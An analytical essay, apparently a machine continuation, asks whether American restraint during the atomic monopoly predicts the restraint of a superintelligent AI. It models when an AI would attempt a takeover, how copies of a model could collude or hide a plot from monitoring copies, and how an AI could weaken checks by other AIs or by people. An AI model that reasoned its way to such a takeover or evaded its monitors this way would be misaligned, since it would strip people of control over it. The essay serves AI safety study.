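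Of the three routes, an attack on command networks looks the most promising. Some command bunkers lie 700 metres underground, too deep for better targeting to help, but the digital links between leaders and weapons lack that protection. Even on this route, the attacker cannot rehearse on the real target. Lalwani asked Rodriguez to imagine telling a president that an AI system had found all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. The president might not believe it, and even if he did, he might not stake his country on it.

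Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has written about the security consequences of very advanced AI, thinks a country could use superintelligent systems to disarm a nuclear-armed enemy. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) summarises his argument, in which these systems would find the enemy's nuclear weapons with better sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. The country that did this would soon be the only nuclear power and could dictate terms to everyone else. Winter-Levy named Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, as another writer who has described such complete dominance.

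Goldstein and Salib are unsure how usable an AI's advantage would be. They point out that nuclear weapons run on old, simple technology and are not connected to networks, so nobody can hack them directly, although the systems that relay launch orders may be vulnerable. A frightened government could let more people order a launch, or build a "dead hand" that fires automatically unless someone keeps cancelling it. It could also threaten to set off a hidden stockpile on its own soil and ruin the climate for everyone, which no missile defence would stop. All of these measures would make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

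The sceptics have the better argument about any AI that resembles a faster intelligence analyst, because their points about seawater and decoys do not depend on how clever the searcher is. They have less to say about an AI that invents methods no one has thought of, and Winter-Levy admitted that such methods are hard to reason about in advance. He also conceded that if AI improves faster than other countries can adapt, those countries' weapons could be exposed for periods.

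Winter-Levy argued from the atomic monopoly that norms might restrain a country even if AI gave it a perfect first strike. He said the United States did not act on its advantage partly because its leaders did not want to look like aggressors and thought the public would not tolerate a pre-emptive strike. But the American advantage was nowhere near a perfect first strike, so the monopoly is poor support for his claim.

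### An AI as the attacker

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening to destroy something the attacker values, and it is less clear what that would be for an AI. A government would hesitate to bomb data centres in its own cities, or in an ally's. An AI with copies in many countries might not lose much if one of those countries attacked it. But an AI that still needed power stations, chip factories and people to run them would lose a great deal in a nuclear war, whoever started it. Deterrence might restrain such an AI better than it restrains a reckless government.

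An AI might also be able to gain power without doing anything about nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib note that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the stakes for Americans were too low to risk a Russian counterstrike. Countries can credibly threaten nuclear war only over their most basic interests. An AI could gain control of companies, supply chains and government offices in steps too small to justify such a threat. By the time the stakes were high enough, it might have influence over the people who would carry out the threat.

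Winter-Levy's practical objections apply less well to an AI than to a state. He expects governments to be slow to use a breakthrough because they have to test it, rewrite military doctrine and retrain large organisations. An AI acting without a government could skip most of these steps. But, like a government, it could not test a first strike on the real target, and it might have just as much reason to doubt its plan.

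### Secrecy, copying and holding on

After Hiroshima, the world knew that America had the bomb, but not how many bombs it had. An AI's advantage could be harder to see. Winter-Levy distinguished a sudden improvement in processing intelligence, which rivals might never notice, from filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, which they could observe and respond to. People would get some warning if an AI's lead depended on physical construction, but might get none if it came from hacking or from analysing data already collected.

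The speed of copying matters because a short lead puts pressure on its owner to use it. The historian Gordin shows in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that Americans badly misjudged theirs. General Groves told the Senate in November 1945 that the Soviet Union would need 15 to 20 years if it worked in complete secrecy. In September 1948 the CIA thought a Soviet test would most likely come in mid-1953, but it came in August 1949. Some outsiders who knew less about the American project guessed better. Groves knew that the United States and its partners controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he paid too little attention to Soviet spies in his own project and to how hard Stalin could push the Soviet economy.

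An AI that expected a rival system within months would be under more pressure to act than American leaders were, and it might forecast its rival's progress better than Groves did. But its lead could be too short to use, since even an excellent plan takes time to carry out.

Holding on to power is often harder than seizing it. Winter-Levy pointed out that the United States had overwhelming technology in Vietnam and against the Taliban, but lost both long wars. An AI could perhaps staff an occupation with copies of itself, and would not have to worry about voters tiring of the war, but it would still have to control people who did not want it there.

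An AI's advantage may also last longer than the atomic monopoly did. The monopoly ended after four years, whether or not the United States used it, and after that the Soviet Union could protect itself. An AI with a secure advantage might keep it for decades, and it would have to hold back for all that time. An actor with a 10 percent chance of attacking in any given year would have about a 66 percent chance of getting through four years without attacking, but only about a 4 percent chance of getting through thirty. Four years of restraint are therefore compatible with a yearly risk that would be intolerable if the advantage were permanent, especially since an AI's takeover might be impossible to undo.

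### Weak, partial and complete advantages

If an AI's advantage is weak, other countries can still retaliate and the AI still depends on people to keep it running. The American case is then a reasonable comparison, since the United States also held back when attacking looked like a poor idea. But the AI's restraint would not show that it is safe to make stronger. People's safety would depend on submarines, decoys and control over the power supply, and they would have to keep improving all of these as the AI improved.

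An AI with a partial advantage, able to do enormous damage but not sure of winning, is the closest match to the United States of 1949. The American record is mildly reassuring here, because the United States did not gamble on an attack, even though some people proposed one and it expected to lose its lead eventually. Whether an AI would gamble depends on its goals, its attitude to risk, and whether it expects its position to improve or worsen.

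If the AI's advantage is complete, meaning that it could disarm everyone with little risk or effort and keep control afterwards, the atomic monopoly offers almost no comparison. Retaliation, ruined cities and the burden of occupation gave Washington strong reasons to hold back, and this AI would have none of them. Some American officials may have preferred restraint enough to hold back without those reasons, but they never faced that choice. American restraint therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one in this case, and any expectation that the AI would hold back has to come from evidence about its own preferences.

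## Whether an AI's values and attitude to risk would hold it back

An AI that could take control with little risk or loss would hold back only if it preferred to. Three of the five restraints on Bostrom's list concern how an actor weighs such a choice: diminishing returns, decision rules that do not maximise, and uncertainty about the result.

### Diminishing returns

Most people would refuse to bet everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because losing it all would hurt them more than doubling it would please them. The bet is an example from Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, a short account of Bostrom's argument. According to the encyclopedia entry *Nick Bostrom*, Bostrom thinks this aversion to risk evolved in humans, so a superintelligent machine might not share it.

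In decision theory, utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. An agent that maximises expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. If each extra unit of resources adds less utility than the one before, the agent has diminishing returns and will turn down some gambles that would increase its resources on average.

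Suppose an AI holds a tenth of the world's resources. If it attempts a takeover, it gets everything if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If having everything has a utility of 1 and having nothing has a utility of 0, the expected utility of the attempt is its chance of success. The AI therefore attempts the takeover if that chance is greater than the utility of the tenth it already has.

An AI with linear utility values a tenth of the world's resources a tenth as much as all of them, so it will attempt a takeover rather than settle for a tenth if its chance of success is above 10 percent. If utility is the square root of the AI's share, the threshold is 32 percent. If utility is the share raised to the power 0.1, the threshold is 79 percent. That last AI is very cautious because it values a tenth of the world nearly four fifths as much as the whole.

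At a 95 percent chance of success, all three attempt the takeover. An AI of this kind would refuse only if the exponent were below about 0.022, which would mean it valued a tenth of the world at more than 95 percent of the value of the whole.

But if Truman's advisers had thought an attack had only a 5 percent chance of bringing lasting control, even the AI with linear utility would have held back in his place. American restraint would then not show that American leaders were especially cautious, and it would be very weak evidence about what a cautious agent would do with better odds.

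The thresholds also depend on what the AI expects if it waits. If there is an even chance that its developers will replace it and leave it with nothing, waiting is worth half as much, and the thresholds fall to 0.05, 0.16 and 0.40. A cautious AI that expects to be replaced might therefore gamble more readily than a bolder one that feels safe.

An AI with logarithmic utility would be more averse to loss. It would regard losing everything as infinitely bad, so it would never stake its whole share unless success were certain. This holds only if failure would leave it with nothing. If hidden copies of the AI would still control a thousandth of the world's resources after a failed attempt, it would try whenever its chance of success was above two thirds. If they would control only a millionth, the threshold would be five sixths. An AI that can copy itself therefore has an obvious way to limit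 its losses that Truman lacked.

A commenter in Grace's reading group similarly thought that the United States would probably have refused an even chance of world dominance or destruction, but that an AI with no aversion to risk and no absolute moral rules might accept it, given how much it could gain over the very long term. Of the three AIs in the example, those with linear and square-root utility would accept these odds. The third would accept only if its chance of success were above 79 percent.

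### What would still prevent an attempt

Satisfaction with what it has could stop an AI at 95 percent. If its utility stops rising once it has a tenth of the world's resources, it has nothing to gain from the rest. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an even more modest goal. His superintelligent agent, Sia, wants only to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would only delay the milk.

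But a satisfied AI might still want control to protect what it has. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, distinguishes agents that are easy to please from those that are hard to please. An easy-to-please agent finds most outcomes nearly ideal, so it wants power mainly to prevent the few bad ones. If the satisfied AI had a 50 percent chance of being replaced, it would attempt a takeover whenever its chance of success was above 50 percent. Satisfaction therefore restrains an AI only while its position is secure, and people may have good reasons not to make it secure.

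An AI could also dislike taking over. Suppose its utility is 0 if it has nothing and 1 if it has everything, and that attempting a takeover lowers its utility by a fixed amount whether or not it succeeds. It then refuses if that amount is larger than the chance of success minus the utility of its present share.

| Utility of the AI's share | Chance of success above which it attempts a takeover, with no aversion | Aversion needed to stop it at 95% | Aversion needed to stop it if success is certain |
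|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Square root | 0.32 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Power 0.1 | 0.79 | 0.16 | 0.21 |

The last column matters most for an AI with a complete advantage. Once success is certain, caution alone stops none of the three AIs, but a large enough aversion to domination stops all of them. Diminishing returns still reduce the aversion needed, and the most cautious AI needs less than a quarter as much as the linear one. If developers partly succeeded both in making an AI cautious and in making it dislike domination, the combination might stop it even if neither would alone.

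The table is based on a prize of fixed size. If controlling the Earth also gave the AI access to resources elsewhere in space, the gain to an AI with linear utility would keep growing and eventually outweigh any fixed aversion. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, calls this rapid swamping, where an agent dislikes disempowering people but another goal can become valuable enough to outweigh that dislike. Thorstad distinguishes it from catastrophic underweighting, where the agent cares far too little about human disempowerment to begin with.

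### Rules and roles

A flat refusal, which philosophers call a side-constraint, avoids swamping because the agent doesn't weigh it against anything. Thorstad gives an everyday example close to this. Money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he might occasionally compromise these values, but says he would not abandon them for a large gain.

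A side-constraint works only against the acts it covers. An AI that refuses to kill could still press the button in Bostrom's push-button case. An AI that refuses to seize power might still accept it gradually, as people handed over one task after another. The constraint would have to cover both cases, and the AI would have to recognise when it was breaking it.

Satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough, is a less reliable restraint than it may sound. A satisficing AI isn't averse to taking over, even though it isn't trying to get as much as possible. If the first acceptable plan it finds involves seizing a country's power grid, it may use that plan.

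People also hold back because of the role they think they are playing. When Truman called preventive war the weapon of dictators, he appealed to an idea of how leaders of free countries act. An AI might learn the role of an assistant, which doesn't include governing the people it assists. Like a side-constraint, the restraint that comes from a role need not weaken as the odds of success improve. But people might give the AI a different role, such as directing a war, in which defeating opponents is the whole job. Even the role of an assistant becomes hard to interpret when someone asks for help with something that would require enormous power.

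### Uncertainty about the result

If a superintelligence could foresee the results of its actions better than people can, as Bostrom suggests, uncertainty would restrain it less. In the takeover example, the chance of success already includes uncertainty about whether the plan will work. An AI might also be unsure whether it would like the world it had taken over, which would lower the utility of winning.

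One of Gallow's results seems to favour caution. Suppose we know nothing about Sia's desires, so we draw them at random, using the same normal distribution for her desire for each possible world. She is then somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of an act with many possible results averages over all of them, so good and bad results partly cancel out and the act is seldom the best or the worst option.

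Gallow measures how much an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each possible world, adding up the squares and taking the square root. An act with one certain result scores 1, while an act that spreads its probability evenly over four worlds scores 0.5. Our guesses about how highly Sia values the second act therefore spread half as widely around the average as our guesses about the first.

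It isn't clear whether this bias would make Sia more or less likely to attempt a takeover. A world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of an attempt to get rid of them would depend on how they responded, which is hard to predict. If Gallow is right that their response is the main source of uncertainty, the bias favours restraint only while people can still resist.

Diminishing returns and uncertainty therefore restrain an AI less as its advantage grows, and least when its advantage is complete. Still, they are the restraints we could most reasonably expect any capable agent to share with the American leaders of 1949, so they are good candidates for the general cause of restraint in hypothesis G. A firm value against domination need not weaken as the AI's advantage grows, because it doesn't depend on the AI's chance of success.

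### Values and the size of an advantage

Values also affect whether an agent has a decisive advantage. In an online discussion called *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, a commenter guessed that the United States did not strike first because killing millions without a claim of self-defence would have been politically unacceptable. The commenter added that whether a lead is decisive "depends on one's values and philosophical outlook in general".

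A government that would never kill a million civilians cannot use nuclear bombs to dominate anyone, and a rival who knows this has little to fear. A government with the same bombs that doesn't care how many people die may be able to dictate terms. Similarly, an AI that is indifferent to casualties could have a decisive advantage well before an equally capable AI that wants to avoid them. Improving an AI's values could therefore delay the point at which only its restraint protects us.

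This also blurs the distinction between restraint by preference and restraint by lack of opportunity. If a government's values rule out the only attack likely to work, it has no usable opportunity, even if its generals say they could win. We can preserve the distinction by specifying a weapon first, then asking whether an actor would use it knowing it would succeed, and whether its reason for refusing would also apply to a cleaner weapon.

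The commenter also suggested that American leaders may have misunderstood their own values, and that on reflection they perhaps should have made the threat if it would have prevented a greater danger later. Another participant thought that von Neumann was right if the Cold War had a 90 percent chance of ending in total nuclear war. A forecast like that could change the mind of even an AI opposed to domination, as Russell's forecasts led him to recommend an ultimatum. The exceptions would be an AI that refused to dominate whatever the consequences, or one that had learned to distrust such arguments.

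### Why many goals might lead to the same place

The main argument for doubting that an AI would value restraint is that control is useful for many purposes. Its supporters combine two of Bostrom's claims. The orthogonality thesis is that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal, so great intelligence does not guarantee humane values. The instrumental convergence thesis is that agents with very different final goals will tend to want some of the same means, such as survival and resources.

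*Instrumental Convergence*, from the website of If Anyone Builds It, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, compares means that are useful for almost any goal to petrol, which nearly every driver needs whatever the destination. On this view, an AI with strange goals would endanger people through indifference, without wishing them harm.

Tarsney tried to state the argument precisely. He assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and whose goals we know almost nothing about. We have no reason to think it favours one outcome over another, and we can rule out only complete indifference to everything. He then compares the positions the agent could choose by the range of outcomes it could bring about from each, including outcomes it could make more or less likely but not guarantee.

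An agent is more likely to choose one position over another if it offers everything the other does and something extra. If the position improves the agent's options in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Extra money or computing power might come close to this, since both help with nearly any goal. Survival also fits well, because a surviving agent could usually do nothing and get the same results as if it had been destroyed.

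Most real choices involve trade-offs, and Tarsney proves that we can't always rank two positions by how much power they offer. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any single outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely, at about 11 percent each. The other lets it raise the probability of any single outcome to 25 percent, leaving the rest at about 8 percent each. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one prefers the first position, which guarantees it a good result. An agent that wants only one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a better chance of getting that outcome. We therefore can't predict an agent's choice without knowing something about its goals.

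This problem mostly disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected utility would prefer another position to that one, and nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. He concludes that it would tempt most such agents unless they already had very good prospects or would lose a great deal in getting it. These exceptions match the example above, where the AI's present share and its aversion to takeover hold it back.

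Tarsney thinks the usefulness of power may be a poor guide to how an agent will behave in a world with many strong actors, where seeking power is risky and means giving up other things. The world of 1949 fits that description fairly well, so American restraint is compatible with his argument and does little to test it. His argument is most useful for predicting the behavior of an agent with a good chance of near-absolute power, which the United States never had.

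Tarsney doubts the usual arguments that any sufficiently capable agent must maximise expected utility, and he does not claim that developers will produce AIs with random goals. He adds that one agent's power need not reduce another's. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept anyone's choice of toppings, each has absolute power over the order. People would lose power to an AI only where it wanted something different from them and would not give way.

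He also considers agents with an aversion to seeking power, who could turn down even an option that improved their position in every way. But if we know nothing about an agent's preferences, an attraction to power is just as likely as an aversion, so we should still expect agents to lean towards power on balance. To expect restraint, we need a specific reason to think the AI dislikes domination.

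### The criticisms by Gallow and Thorstad

Tarsney wrote partly in response to Gallow and an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. Gallow and Thorstad both accept that power can be useful but deny that we can infer from this what an AI would do. Gallow says that being a billionaire might help him pursue his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he would rather spend the time on other things and might fail.

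One reply is that gaining power would have much smaller drawbacks for a superintelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks are small is making an assumption about the agent's desires. He is right about drawbacks such as having to interrupt other work, which depend on how much the agent dislikes the interruption. But the reply is partly right, because the risk of failure falls as an agent becomes more capable, whatever it wants.

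Gallow finds that agents with random desires tend not only to leave less to chance but also to keep their present desires and to choose acts that give them more choices later. For example, one such agent, Sia, might be offered ten prizes, one a day, in a game that ends when she takes one. If each prize is equally likely to be her favourite, the chance that she takes the first is only one in ten.

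Gallow shows that a preference for more choices is not always a preference for power, though it can look like one. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Roulette leads to more possible choices, so she is more likely to play it, although it could kill her. Getting rid of people might also leave her with fewer choices to make, since other agents force decisions on her. He concludes that the three biases "at best weakly support" Bostrom's view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

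Much of the disagreement with Tarsney depends on how finely we describe what an agent wants. Gallow's agent, Sia, can care about her own actions as well as their results. An AI that wants to calculate the digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt its work to take over the world, even if the takeover would let it calculate far more digits later. Tarsney's main results concern agents that care only about final outcomes, and for them the interruption is worthwhile if it leads to a better outcome. An AI designed to achieve results in the world is probably closer to Tarsney's agents, and one trained to behave in particular ways to Gallow's.

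Thorstad's objection is about degree. He accepts that most people pursue money to some extent, but points out that few rob banks for it and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Most people wouldn't even want to. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe therefore has to show that many AIs would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and would accept that result. He concludes that the leading arguments don't show this.

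One of those arguments rests on a 2021 mathematical result by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Roughly, they showed that if you reassign an agent's rewards among the possible states of the world, most reassignments favour keeping options open, and therefore avoiding shutdown, which leaves the agent with none. Thorstad invents a place called Dreamland to cast doubt on this argument. An agent there can move freely between a great many states, but it can never leave, and all it can do is something harmless like counting sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would go to Dreamland. If a sophisticated agent would see that those states are much alike, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour.

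He adds that being able to describe a goal doesn't make it likely. He would rather help an old woman across the street than rob her, and listing many other crimes he could commit against her would not make him more likely to commit one. His values came from his upbringing, not from a random draw from that list. The comparison supports his point, but how far it applies to an AI depends on whether training shapes the AI's values as his upbringing shaped his.

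Neither Gallow nor Thorstad shows that a dominant AI would hold back. Gallow calls for empirical work on what desires AI systems are likely to have, and Thorstad says that more substantive assumptions about their learning and training are needed. Tarsney replies to demands for precise estimates that even a 50 percent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough to worry about.

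### Human writing and training in values

The best reason for hope is that developers train language models on vast amounts of human writing, which is full of moral judgements, so the models' goals aren't drawn at random. Thorstad argues that this training gives the models a good understanding of morality and of what people mean by their instructions. Earlier systems often lacked this understanding. One learned to put a bucket over its head because its developers rewarded it for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes. Another, trained to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests.

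To illustrate the difference, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up its research. It answered that it would not, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and end suffering without causing unnecessary harm.

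The answer shows that the model could recognise a terrible reading of an instruction and object to it correctly, but not what a far more capable system would do with a real opportunity. Thorstad accepts that an AI that wanted to disempower people would have little reason to say so. An AI can also understand a moral rule without caring about it, as many criminals do. How present systems behave in tests and real incidents is better evidence than their answers to hypothetical questions.

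Because language models are trained on human writing, the American case may be relevant to them in a way it would not be to a machine of some other origin. The kind of writing developers use covers Truman's rejection of preventive war and the moral tradition behind it. If American leaders held back partly because of scruples that people pass on in words, a language model might acquire similar scruples. This makes it less obvious that machines would lack this cause of restraint.

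The same writing contains Russell's ultimatum, Matthews's call to become aggressors for peace, and many admiring accounts of conquerors. A model trained only to predict text has to represent all of these points of view, so developers train it further to act in particular ways, and several companies write down the principles they want it to follow. Those principles could include a flat refusal to take control of people. Such a refusal would be closer to the side-constraint that an AI with a complete advantage would need than anything the documents of 1949 show about American officials.

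The training might not produce that refusal. The model might instead learn a narrower rule that leads to the same behaviour in training, such as to avoid taking control when its developers would object, or when it would probably fail. Neither rule would hold it back once it had a complete advantage and its developers' objections no longer mattered to it.

A sincere value against domination would also have to last. The bias Gallow finds towards keeping one's present desires is encouraging. In one of his examples, Sia can keep her desires and then choose freely between two prizes, or change them so that she will choose the first prize. If she is equally likely to care most about any of the three possible results, she keeps her desires two times out of three. But *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper by Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a co-author, argues that an agent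 can be instrumentally rational without preserving its goals. If so, an AI opposed to domination might not protect that value when it modified itself or built a successor, unless it also cared about keeping it.

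## Whether an AI would face anything like a state's checks and accountability

Truman could not have attacked the Soviet Union alone. He needed officials to release the bombs, crews to drop them and allies to lend airfields, and he had to expect voters and foreign governments to judge him afterwards. These checks would have restrained him to some extent whatever his values were. If they account for much of American restraint, that restraint is weak evidence about how an AI would act, unless people or other systems could check the AI in a similar way.

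### Who could have stopped an American attack

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the army handed its atomic bombs over to the Atomic Energy Commission, run by five civilians, at the start of 1947. The armed forces could get them back only if the president ordered it, so a general who wanted a war would have had no atomic bombs to use. In July 1948, during the Berlin crisis, Defense Secretary Forrestal asked Truman to give the military custody, and Truman refused.

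The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 restrained generals much more than the president. Truman could order the Atomic Energy Commission to release bombs to the military, and NSC-30, a 1948 policy paper, left the decision to use them to him. The commissioners could have stalled or resigned, and officers could have refused to obey, but the Act didn't require him to get anyone's agreement.

Congress had the power to declare war and controlled federal spending. But a public debate would have made a surprise attack difficult, so a president set on attacking would have had a reason to avoid Congress. Truman sent troops to Korea in 1950 without asking for a declaration of war, and Congress did not stop him.

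Voters in the November 1948 election could have punished Truman for an atomic attack, but only after it had happened, and they knew very little about the weapons. Newspapers could not report how many bombs there were, because the number was secret. The public could object to the idea of an attack but had no way to judge whether a particular one would work.

Allies had more practical leverage over American policy. American war plans relied on foreign airfields, above all in Britain, because the B-29 had limited range. Britain also had a formal veto for a time, since the secret Quebec Agreement of 1943 barred either country from using the bomb against anyone else without the other's consent. Some American senators were appalled when they learned of this in 1947, and Britain gave up the veto in January 1948. The American stockpile roughly quadrupled that year, by the official count.

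Later presidents loosened the checks further. A 1956 policy allowed the president to authorise the use of nuclear weapons in advance, and in 1957 Eisenhower gave some commanders secret instructions to use them in certain circumstances if they could not reach him. Admiral Harry Felt, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, regularly lost contact with Washington for part of the day and passed the authority on to officers below him. Until October 1968, another plan called for a full nuclear attack on both the Soviet Union and China if an attack killed the president or left him out of reach, regardless of who had attacked. The government did not officially confirm until 1998 that it had given commanders such authority, and voters could not hold presidents accountable for instructions they did not know about.

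Officials had a serious reason for this, since waiting for the president might have left the country unable to respond. People who use AI will face a similar problem whenever it makes decisions faster than they can review them. They may give up a check on it even if no one wants it to have more power.

Nobody knows how well the checks of 1945 to 1949 would have held, because Truman never tried to order an attack. They probably worked mostly because leaders expected opposition, as NSC-68's attention to public reactions suggests. In a comment on her own reading group, Katja Grace thought that the United States might have been able to dominate the world with its bombs, but that any small group inside it would have found this hard. If she is right, American leaders would probably have held back whether or not all capable agents share some cause of restraint. Their restraint is then even weaker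 evidence of such a cause, with a likelihood ratio closer to one.

### Bostrom's hundred conspirators

In discussing internal coordination, Bostrom describes a different check, the members' fear of one another. He imagines a group of a hundred people in which sixty could seize power and exclude the other forty. Thirty-five of the sixty could then exclude the other twenty-five, and twenty of those thirty-five could exclude the other fifteen. Since nobody can be sure of ending up among the winners, each of the hundred has a reason to uphold the existing rules.

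Suppose the hundred share power equally, with 1 percent each, and all have the same chance of being among the final twenty, who would have 5 percent each. A member then has a one-in-five chance of holding 5 percent, so on average he gains nothing, even if the purges destroy nothing. If he has diminishing returns to power, he loses on average. With the square-root utility from the earlier takeover example, his expected utility falls by about 55 percent.

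People who can reason several steps ahead might still seize power. Suppose that any strict majority of a group can expel the rest, that all members are equally strong, and that each wants the largest share they can safely keep. Two people are safe from each other, since neither is a majority. Three are not, because two can expel the third. Four are safe again, because any three who expelled the fourth would become an unsafe group of three, so whoever expected to be expelled next would refuse to help. By the same reasoning, the next safe sizes are 8, 16, 32 and so on through the powers of two.

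A hundred is not a safe size, because sixty-four of Bostrom's hundred could expel the other thirty-six and then stop. The fear of further purges would protect the sixty-four from one another, but it would not help the people they had expelled. In real groups, members often can't tell who would side with whom. Bostrom's argument for keeping the rules is strongest when nobody can predict where the expulsions would end.

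The coordination problem is also a better reason to expect restraint from coup plotters than an explanation of Washington's restraint toward the Soviet Union. The United States could have subdued the Soviet Union without taking the vote away from any American. Some Americans might have feared that a government ruling a world empire would soon rule them the same way, but documents from the late 1940s give other reasons for restraint.

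### Many copies of one model

Bostrom's exception for a single unified AI is true almost by definition, because an agent cannot form a majority against itself. But companies run many copies of a model at once, and those copies may not be a single agent.

Whether a hundred copies of an AI have Bostrom's problem depends on what they want. If every copy wants the same result in the world and does not care which copy achieves it, a copy has no reason to fear being one of forty that the other sixty shut down, and it might even volunteer. If each copy cares about its own survival, or only about finishing its own task, the copies have Bostrom's problem in full, however similar they are.

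The copies might also come to act differently, because they receive different instructions and information. If they keep learning from experience, their goals could diverge too. An AI planning a long takeover would have to worry about this, much as a king worries about distant governors. Unlike a king, it could reduce the risk by often restarting its copies from the same original.

Copies are poor monitors of one another for a related reason. Suppose developers use ten copies of a model to watch for a plot, and there is a 20 percent chance that the model would conceal one. If it would, all ten copies stay silent. If it wouldn't, each copy has an independent 50 percent chance of noticing and reporting the plot. The chance that no copy reports it is about 20 percent, and even a thousand copies would not bring that below 20 percent.

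Suppose ten copies of an AI would all make the same choice, and there is a 20 percent chance that they would conceal a plot. If ten people each had a 20 percent chance of concealing it, independently of the others, the chance that none of them would report it would be only about one in ten million, even though each person is no more reliable than each copy. Much of a state's protection comes from having officials who don't all share the same flaw. Groups of AI agents acted together without permission in 2026, so the possibility that many copies would go along with a plot is worth taking seriously.

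### Different models watching one another

Using different models is an obvious improvement. In a 2007 talk, Stephen Omohundro, an early writer on the drives of AI systems, proposed a large community of AIs and people living under a constitution. A participant in Grace's reading group transcribed part of the talk. Omohundro said that the AIs would probably think too fast for people to monitor them, but that "AIs could monitor AIs", and that each member would have an interest in stopping anyone who broke the law. He said that thinking about such a structure was only beginning and would need economists, psychologists and sociologists as well as engineers.

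This proposal would give an AI something like the checks that Truman faced. An AI that wanted control would have to defeat or win over the other AIs, which would have good reason to keep it from becoming strong enough to dominate them. The proposal would work best if developers had trained the AIs separately, because models that learned from the same text in similar ways might share a flaw, just as copies do.

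But AIs that restrain one another would not necessarily protect people. In the majority example, four equally powerful AIs could form a stable group. If people had little power, the four could agree not to attack each other and divide everything else among themselves. Omohundro's constitution would protect people only if people were members and the AIs had reasons to enforce their rights.

Another participant, Diego Caleiro, suggested two ways an AI might weaken such checks. It could create other AIs, or altered copies of itself, that counted as separate entities, so that nobody could hold it responsible for what they did. It could also damage its opponents' ability to work together. He compared this to the Italian mafia, which ran legitimate businesses, controlled part of the police and disrupted the rest. The second tactic would exploit Bostrom's coordination problem, because people would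 be more likely than the copies of a unified AI to distrust one another.

The participant who transcribed Omohundro's talk expected AIs to behave better than people because they would remember more about each other's conduct. This argument has some merit for agents that have to keep dealing with each other, but remembering past wrongs is less useful against an agent that no longer needs anyone's goodwill and cannot be punished.

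### An AI that still needs people

Rulers have always needed many people to cooperate. When hardliners tried to take over the Soviet Union in August 1991, an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. An AI that relied on human soldiers, technicians and power station workers would face this check too, even if all its copies had the same goals.

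A plot is also harder to hide when it needs more people. If an AI needs the knowing help of sixty people, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of exposing the plot, the chance of keeping it secret is less than 5 percent. If the AI needs only six people, the chance is about 74 percent.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, argue that AI could let a small group seize power, because a leader who could hand the work of soldiers and officials to AI systems would need fewer people to cooperate. They are concerned with people who use AI, but AI systems that didn't need human help to seize power for a leader wouldn't need it to seize power for themselves either.

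The two dangers may also be connected. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a person who attempted such a coup would make it very easy for an AI with other aims to take power for itself, because the person would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. The commenter added that an AI handing over the power it had seized would suggest that its developers had succeeded in making it do what people want. That would be more direct evidence about an AI than anything Truman did, though a patient AI might hand over power once and keep it the next time.

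Even while an AI needs people, their ability to refuse may not constrain it much. If it needs a thousand technicians and ten thousand are qualified, nine thousand can refuse without stopping it. It could pay the remaining thousand, threaten them, or divide the work so that none of them knows its purpose; many of the people who built the first atomic bombs did not know what they were making.

An AI's dependence on people is also likely to shrink as robots improve, and an AI that expects this has a reason to wait before seeking power. People would therefore have to use their leverage while the AI still seemed harmless, when they would have the least reason to use it.

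These checks restrain an actor by limiting what it can do, whatever it prefers. Current AI systems are in some ways easier to hold to account than Truman was, because developers can inspect their work, retrain them or shut them down. But if people can still do these things to an AI against its will, it does not have a decisive strategic advantage. Once it has one, nobody else can hold it to account, and only habits or values it formed earlier could restrain it.

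### Whether Americans object to nuclear strikes

Accountability also restrains a leader only if the people who hold him to account object to what he wants to do. Researchers have tested this with survey experiments, which give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of a story and compare their answers. The results do not fit easily with a strong version of Tannenwald's nuclear taboo.

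*Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) found that the American public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Willingness to use them rose sharply when they were better than conventional weapons at destroying important targets. People who opposed using them mostly feared setting a precedent that could lead other states to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies.

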